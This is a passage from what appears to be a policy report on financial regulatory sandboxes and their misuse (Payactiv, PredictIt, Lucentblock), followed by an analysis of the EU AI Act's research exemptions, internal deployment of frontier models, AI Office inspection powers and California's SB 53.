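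Terminating the letter restored Upstart's full exposure to fair lending law but ended its duty to notify the Bureau of changes, so the Bureau had less advance information about the next version of the model than about the previous one. A firm that accepts review only in exchange for an exemption can give up both together, and it has most reason to do so when it is planning a change that the regulator wants to examine. To keep receiving advance notice of changes, the Bureau would have needed a reporting duty that did not depend on the letter. Within weeks, the Bureau had also ended its approval for the wage-advance company Payactiv, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) reported.

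### When a Korean designation runs out

South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) admits a firm to its sandbox by designating its product an "innovative financial service". A designation lasts up to two years, and the FSC can renew it for up to two more. This time limit works well only if permanent rules are ready before the designation ends. If they aren't, a firm that has built up a customer base may have no licence to apply for.

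A dispute in 2026 showed that a firm can be stranded even when a permanent licence becomes available. Lucentblock, a start-up founded in 2018, used the sandbox to run a platform where people buy and trade small stakes in buildings. The Korea Times (2026) reported that it had around 500,000 users and had issued and distributed assets worth 30 billion won, or about $20 million.

In September 2025 the FSC announced a licence for exchanges that trade such fractional investments. According to Bloomingbit's *STO license dominated by former regulators*, the FSC said it would bring the pilot services "into the formal regulatory framework". But it planned to license at most two operators. On 7 January 2026 a commission that reviews applications for the FSC chose two consortia, one led by the Korea Exchange and the other by the trading platform Nextrade. Lucentblock was in neither and accused the Nextrade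 group of taking its technology.

The FSC then left the matter off the agenda of its next meeting, which Digital Today called extremely unusual for an application that had already passed outside evaluation. Financial News (2026) reported that other firms from the same sandbox raised a separate complaint about fairness. On 13 February the FSC gave both consortia preliminary approval. The Nextrade group's approval was conditional, according to Financial News' *OTC trading of fractional investments nears launch* (2026).

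Lucentblock argued that this was the last step for an existing service rather than a new licence. The FSC replied that it had judged applicants on capital, business plans and governance, separately from sandbox experience. Park reports in *Fractional investment license mentioned by President Lee* that the FSC gave Lucentblock a low score for too little capital, a weak plan for running an exchange and inadequate protection against conflicts of interest. Lucentblock's chief executive, Heo Se-young, disputed parts of this assessment.

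The FSC's position is defensible in principle. Running an exchange for a whole market is a different job from running a platform for one's own offerings. If a place in the sandbox guaranteed a licence, the regulator would in effect be deciding whom to license years early, before the product had been tested. But the FSC had promised to bring the pilots into the formal system, which gave firms some reason to expect a place in it, and a cap of two operators meant that even a competent applicant could be rejected.

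Lucentblock must suspend its platform once the new exchange gets final approval, according to Bloomingbit's *Lucentblock rebuts FSC assessment criteria*, although it may move into issuing investments for others to trade. The case was still controversial in June, when Bloomingbit reported that an opposition lawmaker had accused the government of nurturing a start-up for seven years and then handing its business to larger companies. A regulator that ends a test with half a million users draws political criticism, and it would be under even more pressure to extend the test if those users had no replacement to move to.

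### What makes an exit real

Relief should at least have an end date. Newton's had one each time, but it lacked a decision about what should follow. At the end of a test, a regulator can license the firm, change the rule for everyone or end the relief. If it extends the relief, it should have to explain what it still needs to find out and why it could not do so in the time allowed. Otherwise an extension is the easiest choice for both sides, since the firm keeps its business and the regulator avoids a dispute.

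A sandbox also needs a default in case the regulator makes no decision. Letting the relief lapse restores the ordinary rules and stops anyone from prolonging an exemption by doing nothing, as they could if relief continued until someone acted. But a lapse is hard on a firm that applied in good time and is waiting for a slow regulator. A short bridging period would protect that firm. The customer limits and other safeguards of the test should stay in force during that period.

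Finally, people outside the regulator need a record of how each test ended. The British record has little information about the start of the process as well as the end. The FCA explained in *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) that it names accepted firms only once they begin testing, so a firm that drops out earlier never appears on the list.

Canada documents these exits better. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Crypto Platforms Expired Decisions* is a public list of relief that has ended, and New Brunswick's regulator, the FCNB, gives reasons for several of the exits. For example, Bitbuy bought three of the platforms whose relief expired, and Coinsquare later bought Bitbuy. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Crypto Businesses* lists VirgoCX under terms that require it to wind down its registered business. Readers can also use these records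 to trace Newton's renewals from 2022 to 2026 and ask why its temporary relief was still in place.

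## How financial exemptions have been misused

A firm misuses an exemption when it exceeds the conditions or overstates to the public what its admission means. Renewing temporary relief year after year, as Newton did, breaks no rule. Well-documented cases of misuse are rare. Most criticism of sandboxes concerns the incentives they give regulators, which could do damage even if every firm behaved well. Some of the criticism consists of unproven accusations.

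### Payactiv's claim to be "CFPB-approved"

The best-documented case is Payactiv, a Californian company that lets workers draw part of their wages before payday and recovers the money from their next pay cheque. In 2020 it was unclear whether this counted as lending. If it did, the company would have to follow the Truth in Lending Act, the federal law on disclosing the cost of loans.

Payactiv took the question to the CFPB, which ran a sandbox for firms that were unsure how the law applied to them. The CFPB's *Approval Order* (2020), issued on 30 December, stated that the service was not credit as long as it worked as the company had described. Payactiv could advance at most 60% of the wages a worker had already earned. It could charge $1 for a day's access, up to $5 in a two-week pay period, but nothing if the worker's pay went into a Payactiv account. If the payroll deduction failed, the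 company had no claim on the worker. In return, Payactiv was protected from liability under the Act for 24 months. The Bureau took no view on the company's other products or on state wage laws, and wrote that the order "does not constitute the Bureau's endorsement" of the service.

Payactiv's marketing nevertheless called the service "CFPB-approved". According to the company's account, reported by Banking Dive, the Bureau objected to the phrase in January 2021, within weeks of issuing the order. The acceptable wording was that Payactiv "has an Approval Order from CFPB". Its chief executive, Safwan Shah, said there was no precedent for how to describe such an order and saw no need to apologise.

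Shah had a point, because the Bureau itself had used the word "approval" and written that it "approves of" Payactiv offering the service. But a worker who read "CFPB-approved" would probably have thought that a government agency considered the product good, when the Bureau had decided only that one version of it fell outside one legal definition.

On 3 June 2022 the CFPB warned Payactiv that it was considering ending the approval, because the company's public statements had wrongly suggested a CFPB endorsement. On 21 June Payactiv replied that it planned to change its fees. The order covered only the existing product, so the CFPB would have had to modify it to cover new fees. Payactiv instead asked the CFPB to end the approval, which it did on 30 June, six months early. According to the termination order, as quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor, Payactiv wanted to make material changes without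 CFPB review, as Upstart had weeks before. The following week Payactiv announced that it was dropping some fees, so at least part of the change was good for workers.

The evidence that Payactiv misdescribed its approval is strong. The Bureau's 2022 announcement does not quote the statements it objected to, but the company acknowledged the wording. The evidence of harm is much weaker. No court tested the Bureau's view, and nobody appears to have measured how many workers saw the phrase or whether it changed what they did. The Bureau had also become less supportive of the arrangement. In October 2021 a group of 96 organisations and individuals had urged it to treat wage advances as credit, and in May 2022 it had called its own sandbox and no-action letter programmes ineffective. This may help explain why almost 17 months passed between the first objection and the formal warning.

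An accurate statement can also be good advertising. McGuireWoods' *A detailed look at the CFPB's historic approval* (2021) quotes Payactiv's chief legal officer as proud that the company was the "first and only" provider of its kind with such an approval. There is no sign that the Bureau objected, though the remark would have impressed an employer choosing between providers.

A newer Canadian rule covers both sorts of statement. *InnovateSafe* sets out the terms of the sandbox run by the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which oversees investment dealers. Firms must not present participation as regulatory approval or "use it for promotional or commercial purposes". A firm could therefore break the rule by truthfully mentioning its participation in a brochure. CIRO can enforce this easily because advertisements are public, but the rule has little track record so far. The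 first approved tests date from March 2026 and involve five firms, two selling bonds as digital tokens and three holding stablecoins. CIRO also publishes the firms' names and terms, so investors can still treat admission as a good sign even if the firm never mentions it.

### PredictIt and the disputed withdrawal

PredictIt, a market where people bet on political events, seems at first to have exceeded the conditions of its exemption. It began as a research project of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. In October 2014, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, agreed not to recommend enforcement against the university for running the market without registering it as an exchange. The university had promised a small, non-profit market that would supply data to academics. Each trader could invest at most $850, and each contract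 could have at most 5,000 traders.

In August, the CFTC (2022) announced that its staff had withdrawn this permission because the university had violated the terms, but it did not say which ones. In *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, a divided federal appeals court held that the unexplained withdrawal was probably arbitrary and that PredictIt should stay open while the case continued (Duncan, 2023).

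By then the staff had given reasons. They alleged that Aristotle, a for-profit American company, was really operating the market, and they objected to the fees and to a payment of $2,000 a month to the university's subsidiary. Nightingale and Barker (2023), in *Victoria University of Wellington response to CFTC Letter No. 23-03*, denied every charge on the university's behalf. They wrote that the $2,000 only covered costs, and that Aristotle had taken on more work as public interest grew around the 2016 election. Funded accounts rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to 43,000 in 2019. They also said that CFTC staff had asked about Aristotle's role at meetings in 2017 and received answers.

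In a later letter, CFTC staff transferred the permission to a new body, PMRC, and accepted that PMRC could hire Aristotle to run the market from day to day. The regulator thus allowed an arrangement it had earlier treated as a breach. The charge of misuse remains unproven. It is better established that a research exemption came to depend on a commercial operator and that, by the university's account, the regulator knew this for about five years before it acted.

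The Canadian platforms that traded stablecoins against the stated terms of their waivers are a clearer example of firms breaking the conditions of an exemption, but regulators there also knew and let it continue.

The PredictIt ruling also affects how easily a regulator can end an exemption. The court treated the staff's letter as a kind of licence, so a judge could review its withdrawal. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* lists the CFPB and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the agencies the ruling may affect. A duty to give reasons protects honest firms from sudden closure, but it also means more work for a regulator that suspects a breach before it can act, and perhaps a reason to grant fewer exemptions.

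### How a regulator can come to favour its own firms

Neither case required the regulator to side with the firm. Allen argues that sandboxes tend to lead regulators to do so, step by step, even without corruption.

A regulator that publicly selects a few firms from many applicants stakes some of its reputation on them, because their failure would reflect badly on its judgement. Its staff then spend months with each firm and learn about the product mostly from the people selling it. Unless they also consult independent researchers and consumer groups, they may begin to see the product as the firm does, which Allen calls "cognitive capture". The risk is greater when the technology is complicated, because staff who do not fully understand it are less able to challenge what the firm tells them.

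A regulator that has championed a firm has reasons of its own to relax a condition the firm struggles to meet, and may be reluctant to tell other regulators about the firm's problems. Outsiders usually cannot object, since they may never learn the terms the regulator and the firm agreed on. Once the firm has many customers and employees, they too will want the exemption to continue.

Each step is plausible, and outsiders can observe some of them, such as the private negotiation of terms, which is a normal feature of sandboxes. There is much less evidence that regulators end up protecting the firms in their sandboxes. Allen's main example is Sarro's study of the Canadian platforms, which covers a single industry. Regulators can also grow close to the firms they supervise without any sandbox, so a fair test would compare how the same regulator treats firms inside and outside the sandbox.

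Because sandboxes are voluntary, they have another problem, which is easier to establish because it follows from the design. Firms that built their products to comply with existing law don't need a sandbox, and firms that believe the law doesn't cover them don't want one. A regulator therefore learns only about the remaining firms, and only those it accepts. How much this matters depends on what the regulator wants to learn. Malaysia's central bank wanted to know whether remote identity checks worked, and a volunteer could show that as well as any other company. But volunteers who have agreed to be watched are a very poor sample for learning how firms behave when nobody is watching.

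Competition between jurisdictions could weaken the rules further. A country that opens a sandbox signals that it welcomes new firms, but the signal loses value when its neighbours open their own. A regulator that still wants to stand out then has to offer more generous relief or easier entry. Some jurisdictions have openly stated their wish to stand out. The FCA's 2015 plan for its sandbox spoke of remaining "Europe's leading FinTech Hub", and Arizona said its scheme sent a strong message about leading the way.

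Evidence of the relaxation itself is harder to find. Australia's 2020 reform made its exemption more generous, as the theory predicts, but it also made entry stricter. Sandboxes also don't seem to attract many firms. According to Allen, Arizona's had one participant by April 2025 and thirteen former participants from the previous five years, even though no federal sandbox competed with it. A regulator might conclude from such low numbers that it should relax its rules further, or that doing so isn't worthwhile.

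### Riskwashing

In *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, Brown and Piroska (2021) describe the FCA's sandbox as "riskwashing". They coined the term by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. In riskwashing, a regulator makes a product seem safer through activities that imitate, "in a superficial or narrow way", a real effort to assess and reduce risk. They contrast this with "risktaming", which reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

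Brown and Piroska make three criticisms of regulatory sandboxes. A short test on a few selected customers cannot show what a product would do to the financial system if millions used it, yet passing the test may reassure people about that risk. The regulator and the firm talk in private, so they can choose what outsiders hear about the risks. The regulator also helps design the product's safeguards, so it is no longer an independent judge of them.

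The argument is an interpretation of how the sandbox works and is not based on observed harm. Brown and Piroska asked the sandbox team detailed questions, but the team declined to answer and referred them to its website, so they relied on the FCA's public statements and on secondary material from journalists and advisory firms. They do not identify a product that passed a test and then harmed customers, or measure whether people thought tested products were safer. They also say firms get relief from the need for a licence, but the FCA requires firms to be authorised before they test any regulated activity.

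Even so, their point about scale doesn't depend on a scandal, since a test with a few hundred customers cannot reveal an effect that appears only with a million. Whether this amounts to riskwashing depends on what people infer from the test. The "stamp of approval" effect on funding suggests that some investors infer a lot from admission, and Payactiv evidently thought that workers or employers would too. The FCA's refusal to answer questions gives some support to the complaint about privacy, although a regulator can have good reasons to keep a firm's plans confidential.

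The complaint about independence is the weakest of these, because it would apply to almost any close supervision. The FCA's safeguards included refund guarantees and human checks on automated advice, which it might not have obtained if it had worked less closely with firms. Payactiv's approval likewise made its legal protection conditional on low fees and a promise not to pursue workers for debts. Allen doubts that negotiated conditions protect the public as well as the rules they replace, since firms may not understand the harm they could cause. That doubt is fair when the regulator waives a rule, but it applies less when the regulator adds a condition to a rule still in force.

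### Privileges for admitted firms

The same protections can be unfair to competitors. Knight and Mitchell point out in *The Sandbox Paradox* that a sandbox must offer firms something valuable or none will apply, and that whatever it offers gives them an advantage over rivals outside. An admitted firm can start serving customers under a limited licence while a competitor is still paying for a full one. It can ask the regulator what a rule means, while the competitor has to ask a lawyer and gets a less certain answer. It may also be safe from enforcement for conduct that could get the competitor sued.

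Payactiv illustrates the last advantage. A month before approving Payactiv, the CFPB had issued a general opinion that certain wage advances were not credit, but the opinion covered only services that charged workers nothing. A rival with the same $1 fee had no comparable protection unless it obtained its own order.

Entry rules that demand novelty add to the advantage an exemption gives the first firm, because a second firm with the same idea may not count as innovative. Firms already in a scheme also gain from keeping it small, so they have a reason to lobby for narrow entry, and officials can expect favours for granting a scarce exemption. Some schemes try to limit the first firm's advantage. The CFPB let a firm use public information to seek the same relief as an existing product, and Utah counts a competitor's presence in its sandbox in an applicant's favour.

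Knight and Mitchell write that sandboxes are too new, and the data too limited, to show whether the dangers are materialising, and they do not claim that these costs outweigh the benefits. The funding studies fit their concern because admitted firms raised more money, but nobody has shown that better competitors lost out as a result.

### Why there are so few known cases

A decade of sandboxes has produced very few public scandals, and one explanation is that the safeguards work. Regulators refuse most applicants in some schemes, small tests limit the damage, and a firm that hopes for a full licence has good reason to follow the rules. The warning to Payactiv also shows that a regulator will sometimes threaten to end an exemption when a firm breaks its conditions.

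However, CFTC staff seem to rarely revoke no-action relief for substantive reasons, as Kumar, Agbre and Calabro (2022) observe in *CFTC Staff Pull Longstanding No-Action Relief for Event Market PredictIT*. That could mean that most firms comply or that the staff seldom check. Refused applications don't show which explanation is right, because they show only how a regulator treats applicants, not firms it has already granted relief.

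Campaigners sometimes claim more than the record supports. *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services, Fintech, and AI*, Skerry's fact sheet for the American advocacy group Public Citizen, cites evidence that a firm, once accepted, "never escapes" the sandbox. The source is Allen, who relies on Sarro's account of the Canadian crypto platforms. The claim is too broad, because the British insurer Laka moved on to an unrestricted licence.

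The low count may also leave out misuse that is harder to see than the kind that has come to light. Anyone could read Payactiv's marketing, including the Bureau and the consumer groups that opposed it. A firm that quietly exceeds a customer limit or breaches the Swiss deposit cap is much harder to catch. Regulators could audit a random sample of admitted firms to find out how often this happens, and publish the results.

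## What the EU AI Act exempts as research and testing

The research exemptions in the EU's AI Act depend on what a developer intends to do with a model and whether it has already released the model or put it to use, rather than on a numerical limit like the Swiss cap on deposits. Lawyers disagree about what counts as putting a frontier model to use.

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained program, and a system combines a model with other components, such as a user interface. Most duties begin with one of two events. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available on the EU market. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer (an organisation that uses it) or for the provider's own use in the EU (the provider is usually the developer).

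### What each provision leaves out

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, along with their output, that a provider has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Both the development and the use must be scientific, which rules out a general model that a company lends to its scientists and a research model that is later used commercially. The exemption has no time limit and lasts as long as the scientific purpose does. Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, confirms that other systems remain covered even when people use them for research.

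Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, which is ambiguous when the two were built for different purposes. As Pistillo points out, a developer might build a system purely for science around a general model that it did not build for science. It is unclear whether the exemption would then cover the system, the model, both or neither.

Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development activity, including commercial work, until the provider places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 adds that any system that enters the market or service as a result of research must comply with the Act. Tests on real people or in real settings fall outside this exemption and have their own rules in Articles 57 to 61. Pistillo finds it unclear whether Article 2(8) covers every earlier stage, from the first experiments through the main training run to later fine-tuning.

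The third exclusion is in Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before market placement. A model still in development is therefore not legally a general-purpose model, however capable it is. Only placing it on the market ends this exclusion, because the definition does not mention putting it into service.

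Recital 97 narrows the third exclusion slightly, to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Recital 109 seems broader than the articles, because it exempts people who develop "or" use a model for scientific research from the duties on general-purpose models, while Article 2(6) applies only if they do both. Pistillo argues that the article prevails, because under EU case law a recital cannot depart from the provisions it introduces.

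The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, changed other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but left all three exclusions unchanged.

### Whether internal use ends the exemption

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act already covers most internal deployment. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supply for the provider's "own use in the Union". The Act does not define supply, but other EU product laws use the word to mean making something available. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between customers and staff. On this reading, a developer that gives employees in a Paris office an internal coding assistant has put a system into service, and Article 2(8) no longer applies to it.

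Alina Wernick and Kristof Meding of the University of Tübingen worry more that the Act covers too much. But in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, they also accept that in-house use can count as putting an AI system into service.

Applying the Act to the system alone would achieve little. The Act's heaviest duties on systems apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, which would not usually include a tool that writes code for a developer's engineers. The European Parliament and Council also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and include extra duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. For frontier developers, the main issue is therefore whether the Act covers the model itself.

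Pistillo relies on Recital 97 for this second step. Under that recital, when a company builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A company's staff can do little with a bare model until someone connects it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system. If Pistillo is right, the model duties begin when staff in the EU first use the system, even if no customer ever uses it.

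A developer's lawyer could reply that the drafters could have covered putting a model into service and chose not to. Article 2(1)(a), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended, applies to providers who place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it lists only placing on the market. Article 3(63) excludes a model in development from the definition of a general-purpose model until it is placed on the market.

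Recital 97 also states that the duties on general-purpose models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. On this reading, a company could use its most capable model for its own research for years without owing any of these duties.

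But the exception has conditions that frontier developers may struggle to meet. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products is arguably essential to those products, and one that screens job applicants affects their rights. Research on the next model is harder to classify, since the result may become a product or stay inside the company. Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do. A developer could argue that no obligation is relevant until the model is on the market.

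Pistillo's case is stronger for systems, where the words "own use" are in an article, than for models, where it relies on a recital to supply what Article 2(1)(a) leaves out. Recitals are not binding, although courts use them to interpret the articles. The developer's argument has the same weakness, since its exception for internal processes also appears only in a recital.

Pistillo's best reply appeals to the law's purpose. If general-purpose models were exempt whenever a company kept them in-house, the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker models but not the more capable models, which would be strange for a law concerned with systemic risk. But Pistillo concedes that this might fit the drafters' choice to give general-purpose models lighter duties than high-risk systems.

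The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also give some support for coverage. According to Pistillo, their examples of placing on the market include a model "used for internal processes". Internal use may therefore count as placing on the market even without the integration rule. Pistillo is wary of this reading because the two legal events would then mean almost the same thing, and few people would describe giving a tool to one's own staff as placing it on a market.

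Geography limits the argument further. Own use must take place "in the Union", and nobody has settled what that requires of an American company. Even if a developer kept an unreleased system away from its European offices, the Act would still apply if the company used the system's output in the EU, for instance by sending research results from California to colleagues in Dublin. However, the British law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines on transparency give less weight to incidental or unforeseeable use of output in Europe. A developer probably could not call the use incidental if it sent results to its own staff, but it might be able to if a finding reached Europe in a published paper.

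The question remains unsettled. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on digital public services, reported that stakeholders had asked the Commission for more guidance on the research exemptions. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* identifies pre-clinical research and product development as the areas of particular concern. Guidance written for medical researchers might help a frontier developer only indirectly. Slaughter and May wrote in September 2026 that many of the issues most important to providers were still unclear, and Wernick and Meding point to the lack of case law.

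### Where science ends and product research begins

Even if internal use ends the exemption in Article 2(8), Article 2(6) still exempts a model that a company builds and uses only for scientific research. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither. The lack of definitions matters a great deal to AI companies, whose researchers often publish scientific papers about the technology the company sells.

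Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. According to guidance from the European Chemicals Agency, conditions are controlled if the laboratory has measures to minimise or control people's exposure and releases into the environment, such as collecting the waste and letting only qualified staff handle the substance. Product-oriented research means scientific work to further develop a product or substance, and can take place in a pilot plant or even at full production scale.

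The chemicals law looks at the scale of the work as well as its purpose, and Pistillo applies both tests to AI. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault in isolation would count as science. So would a model built for interpretability research, which studies how a network produces its answers. OpenAI, for example, trained models similar to GPT-2, which was long outdated by then, and forced most of their internal connections to zero so that researchers could follow the computation. By contrast, finding a way to use chips more efficiently in training would be product-oriented, because it helps the company build its next model.

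The one-tonne limit is practical because an inspector can check it from purchase records without judging the chemist's intent. The AI Act has no equivalent. Lawmakers could limit computing power, the number of users or the permissions a model receives, but a large experiment is not necessarily a commercial one. Pistillo notes that a paper by one of the teams that discovered the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider had around 3,000 authors, and that work was clearly not product development. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, also sets no size limit on scientific research, which it defines broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. A court that followed the GDPR would treat much more of a company's AI research as science than one that followed REACH.

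Judging whether work is scientific by its purpose works poorly without a limit on scale. A team may study how models learn out of curiosity and find a method that the company uses to train its next product. It is hard to say when such work stopped being scientific. The developer is also the main source of evidence about its own intentions. According to Wernick and Meding, some commentators accept that a corporate unit such as Google Health could sometimes qualify for the scientific exemption.

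Article 2(6) requires a "sole" purpose, which makes the exemption hard to claim for a frontier model. A company that trains a general model to sell, and lets its researchers use it in the meantime, has at least two purposes. The exemption would be easier to claim for a separate model trained only for research. But if that research was meant to improve the company's products, Pistillo would still count it as product-oriented.

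### Why academics may be caught instead

Wernick and Meding warn that publishing a model may fall outside the research exemption, because Article 2(6) exempts putting a system into service for science but does not mention placing it on the market. Uploading a model to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face could count as making it available on the EU market, even if the download is free.

A researcher would then have a provider's duties if the work fell into a regulated category. For a high-risk system, these include risk management throughout the system's life, detailed documentation and security measures. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for work on banned uses of AI, where the exemption is especially narrow. A group that studied a prohibited system built by someone else might be liable as a deployer.

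The exemption for open-source software is narrower than its name suggests, since it does not cover high-risk systems and frees providers of general-purpose models from only some of their duties.

The Act defines making available as supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Wernick and Meding read "commercial" broadly enough to include professional activity, which could cover a university scientist who shares a model for others to study, even though the scientist doesn't seem to be selling anything. They argue that the Act applies to public authorities as well as businesses and that many high-risk uses are in public services, so much of the law would lose its purpose if "commercial" excluded every public body.

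This conflicts with efforts to cover internal deployment. Pistillo's more ambitious argument, that internal use counts as market placement, also depends on a broad reading of "commercial activity". A reading broad enough to cover an AI company's private use of its model could also cover a laboratory that shares one. Pistillo's main argument, which is based on "putting into service" and Recital 97, mostly avoids this problem because it does not depend on the meaning of "commercial".

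The number of academics this would affect is uncertain. Much academic work involves no regulated category, and Wernick and Meding concede that research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement. They are more concerned that cautious university lawyers will advise against publication. They cite the GDPR, which created difficulties for medical research, as a precedent, and estimate the chance that the AI Act will influence research at above 50%. Their estimate is a judgement by analogy, and the influence could be fairly mild.

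Wernick and Meding suggest workarounds, such as publishing a model without the interface that would make it a system, or stating that its intended purpose is scientific research. They doubt that either gives researchers enough certainty and would prefer the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. They also want any relief for academic publishing to be written so that companies can't use it to avoid a provider's duties.

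Together, the two concerns suggest that the exemptions are badly matched to risk, since a company may stay exempt by keeping a powerful model secret while a university may lose its exemption by openly sharing a modest one.

### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is another EU instrument, and it applies earlier in a model's life. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signing does not prove compliance, as Slaughter and May point out, and a developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

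Signatories to the Code promise to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model goes on the market. They may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so developers should test for one of the main dangers of internal use. But each company sets its own risk levels and standard for what is acceptable, as Kwon and Casper note, and it could decide that a model used only by staff needs weaker safeguards.

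The regulator learns less during this period than the promises might suggest, because the developer must provide the most detailed document, the Model Report, only if it places the model on the market. The report contains evaluation results and explains why the developer considers the model safe. It must also describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. These would be very useful facts about internal deployment.

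Kwon and Casper find that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive the Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of the developer's procedures. A regulator could learn from it how a company says it tests its models without learning what its latest model can do.

Developers must also update a Model Report when changes to a model seriously undermine the case for its safety. Access to new tools or more computing power can be such a change. The developer judges whether the change is large enough, and a long series of small improvements might never trigger an update.

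Incident reporting starts earlier, because signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life. A serious cybersecurity breach would count even if the company had never released the model. The Act also requires providers to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, as the Commission's explanation of the rules confirms. Under Article 52, they must do so within two weeks of the model meeting the criteria, or of learning that it will, so the Commission could learn of a model while it is still in training.

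These duties apply only to models that the Act covers. For a model intended for customers, the lifecycle promises also apply during development. The Act covers a model that its developer never intends to release only if internal use counts as placing it on the market. A developer that believes it doesn't would see no legal duty to notify the Commission or report an incident.

### What the AI Office can inspect

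The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness reported. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), and gave the Office separate powers over certain AI systems.

The new powers cover systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. The Office is the only authority that supervises these systems, with some exceptions, such as systems in regulated products and in law enforcement. It also supervises the deployer when that is the provider or another member of its group. A frontier developer whose staff use an assistant built on its own model fits this description well, although the European Parliament and Council did not mention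 internal deployment as a reason for the change.

During an inspection, officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, they can ask national authorities, including the police, for help. The Office can order a company to give access to a system, explain how it works and keep relevant data. It can appoint outside experts to assist. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

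These powers are much stronger than a right to receive summaries. The Office can request information or inspect before it opens a formal investigation, either on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can open a formal investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

The Office's inspection powers also have limits that matter for frontier research. The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, so officials could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco, although the Office can also inspect remotely. The powers exist to enforce the Act, so a developer could challenge an inspection by arguing that its work falls under a research exemption. A national court authorising entry can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the Office's decision was lawful. The first serious inspection of an unreleased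 system might therefore lead to a ruling on internal deployment, which companies and regulators now lack.

The Office would first have to know which system to inspect. The amendments require the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but they do not require developers to register the systems they use internally. If a developer never releases a model and considers its work exempt, the Office might learn of the model only from a complaint, a leak or an accident.

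## What American law requires before a model is released

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. All three laws expressly refer to a developer's internal use of its own models, whereas lawyers have to infer how the EU's AI Act treats such use. None of the three state laws exempts a company's research as such, but most public duties begin only when an outsider gets the model, and the duties before then depend heavily on the developer's own judgement. Only California's law was in force at the start of December 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

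### Who has to comply in California

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and asked a group of experts for a new policy. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls the bill that followed, SB 53, "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

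SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, so the law also addresses dangers from unreleased models.

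The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company can therefore come under the law months before it has anything to release.

The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could fall below this threshold. It would still have to report serious incidents, and to publish some basic facts if it released a model, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of using its models internally. The law's civil penalties also apply only to large developers.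 By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition to cover "well-resourced" developers, a change that could close this gap if the legislature adopted it.

### What counts as deployment

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, copy or modify the model, or build it into other software. Giving the model to employees, or to a third party for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, is not deployment. A company can therefore send an unfinished model to an outside testing group, or to a contractor who helps train it, without publishing anything.

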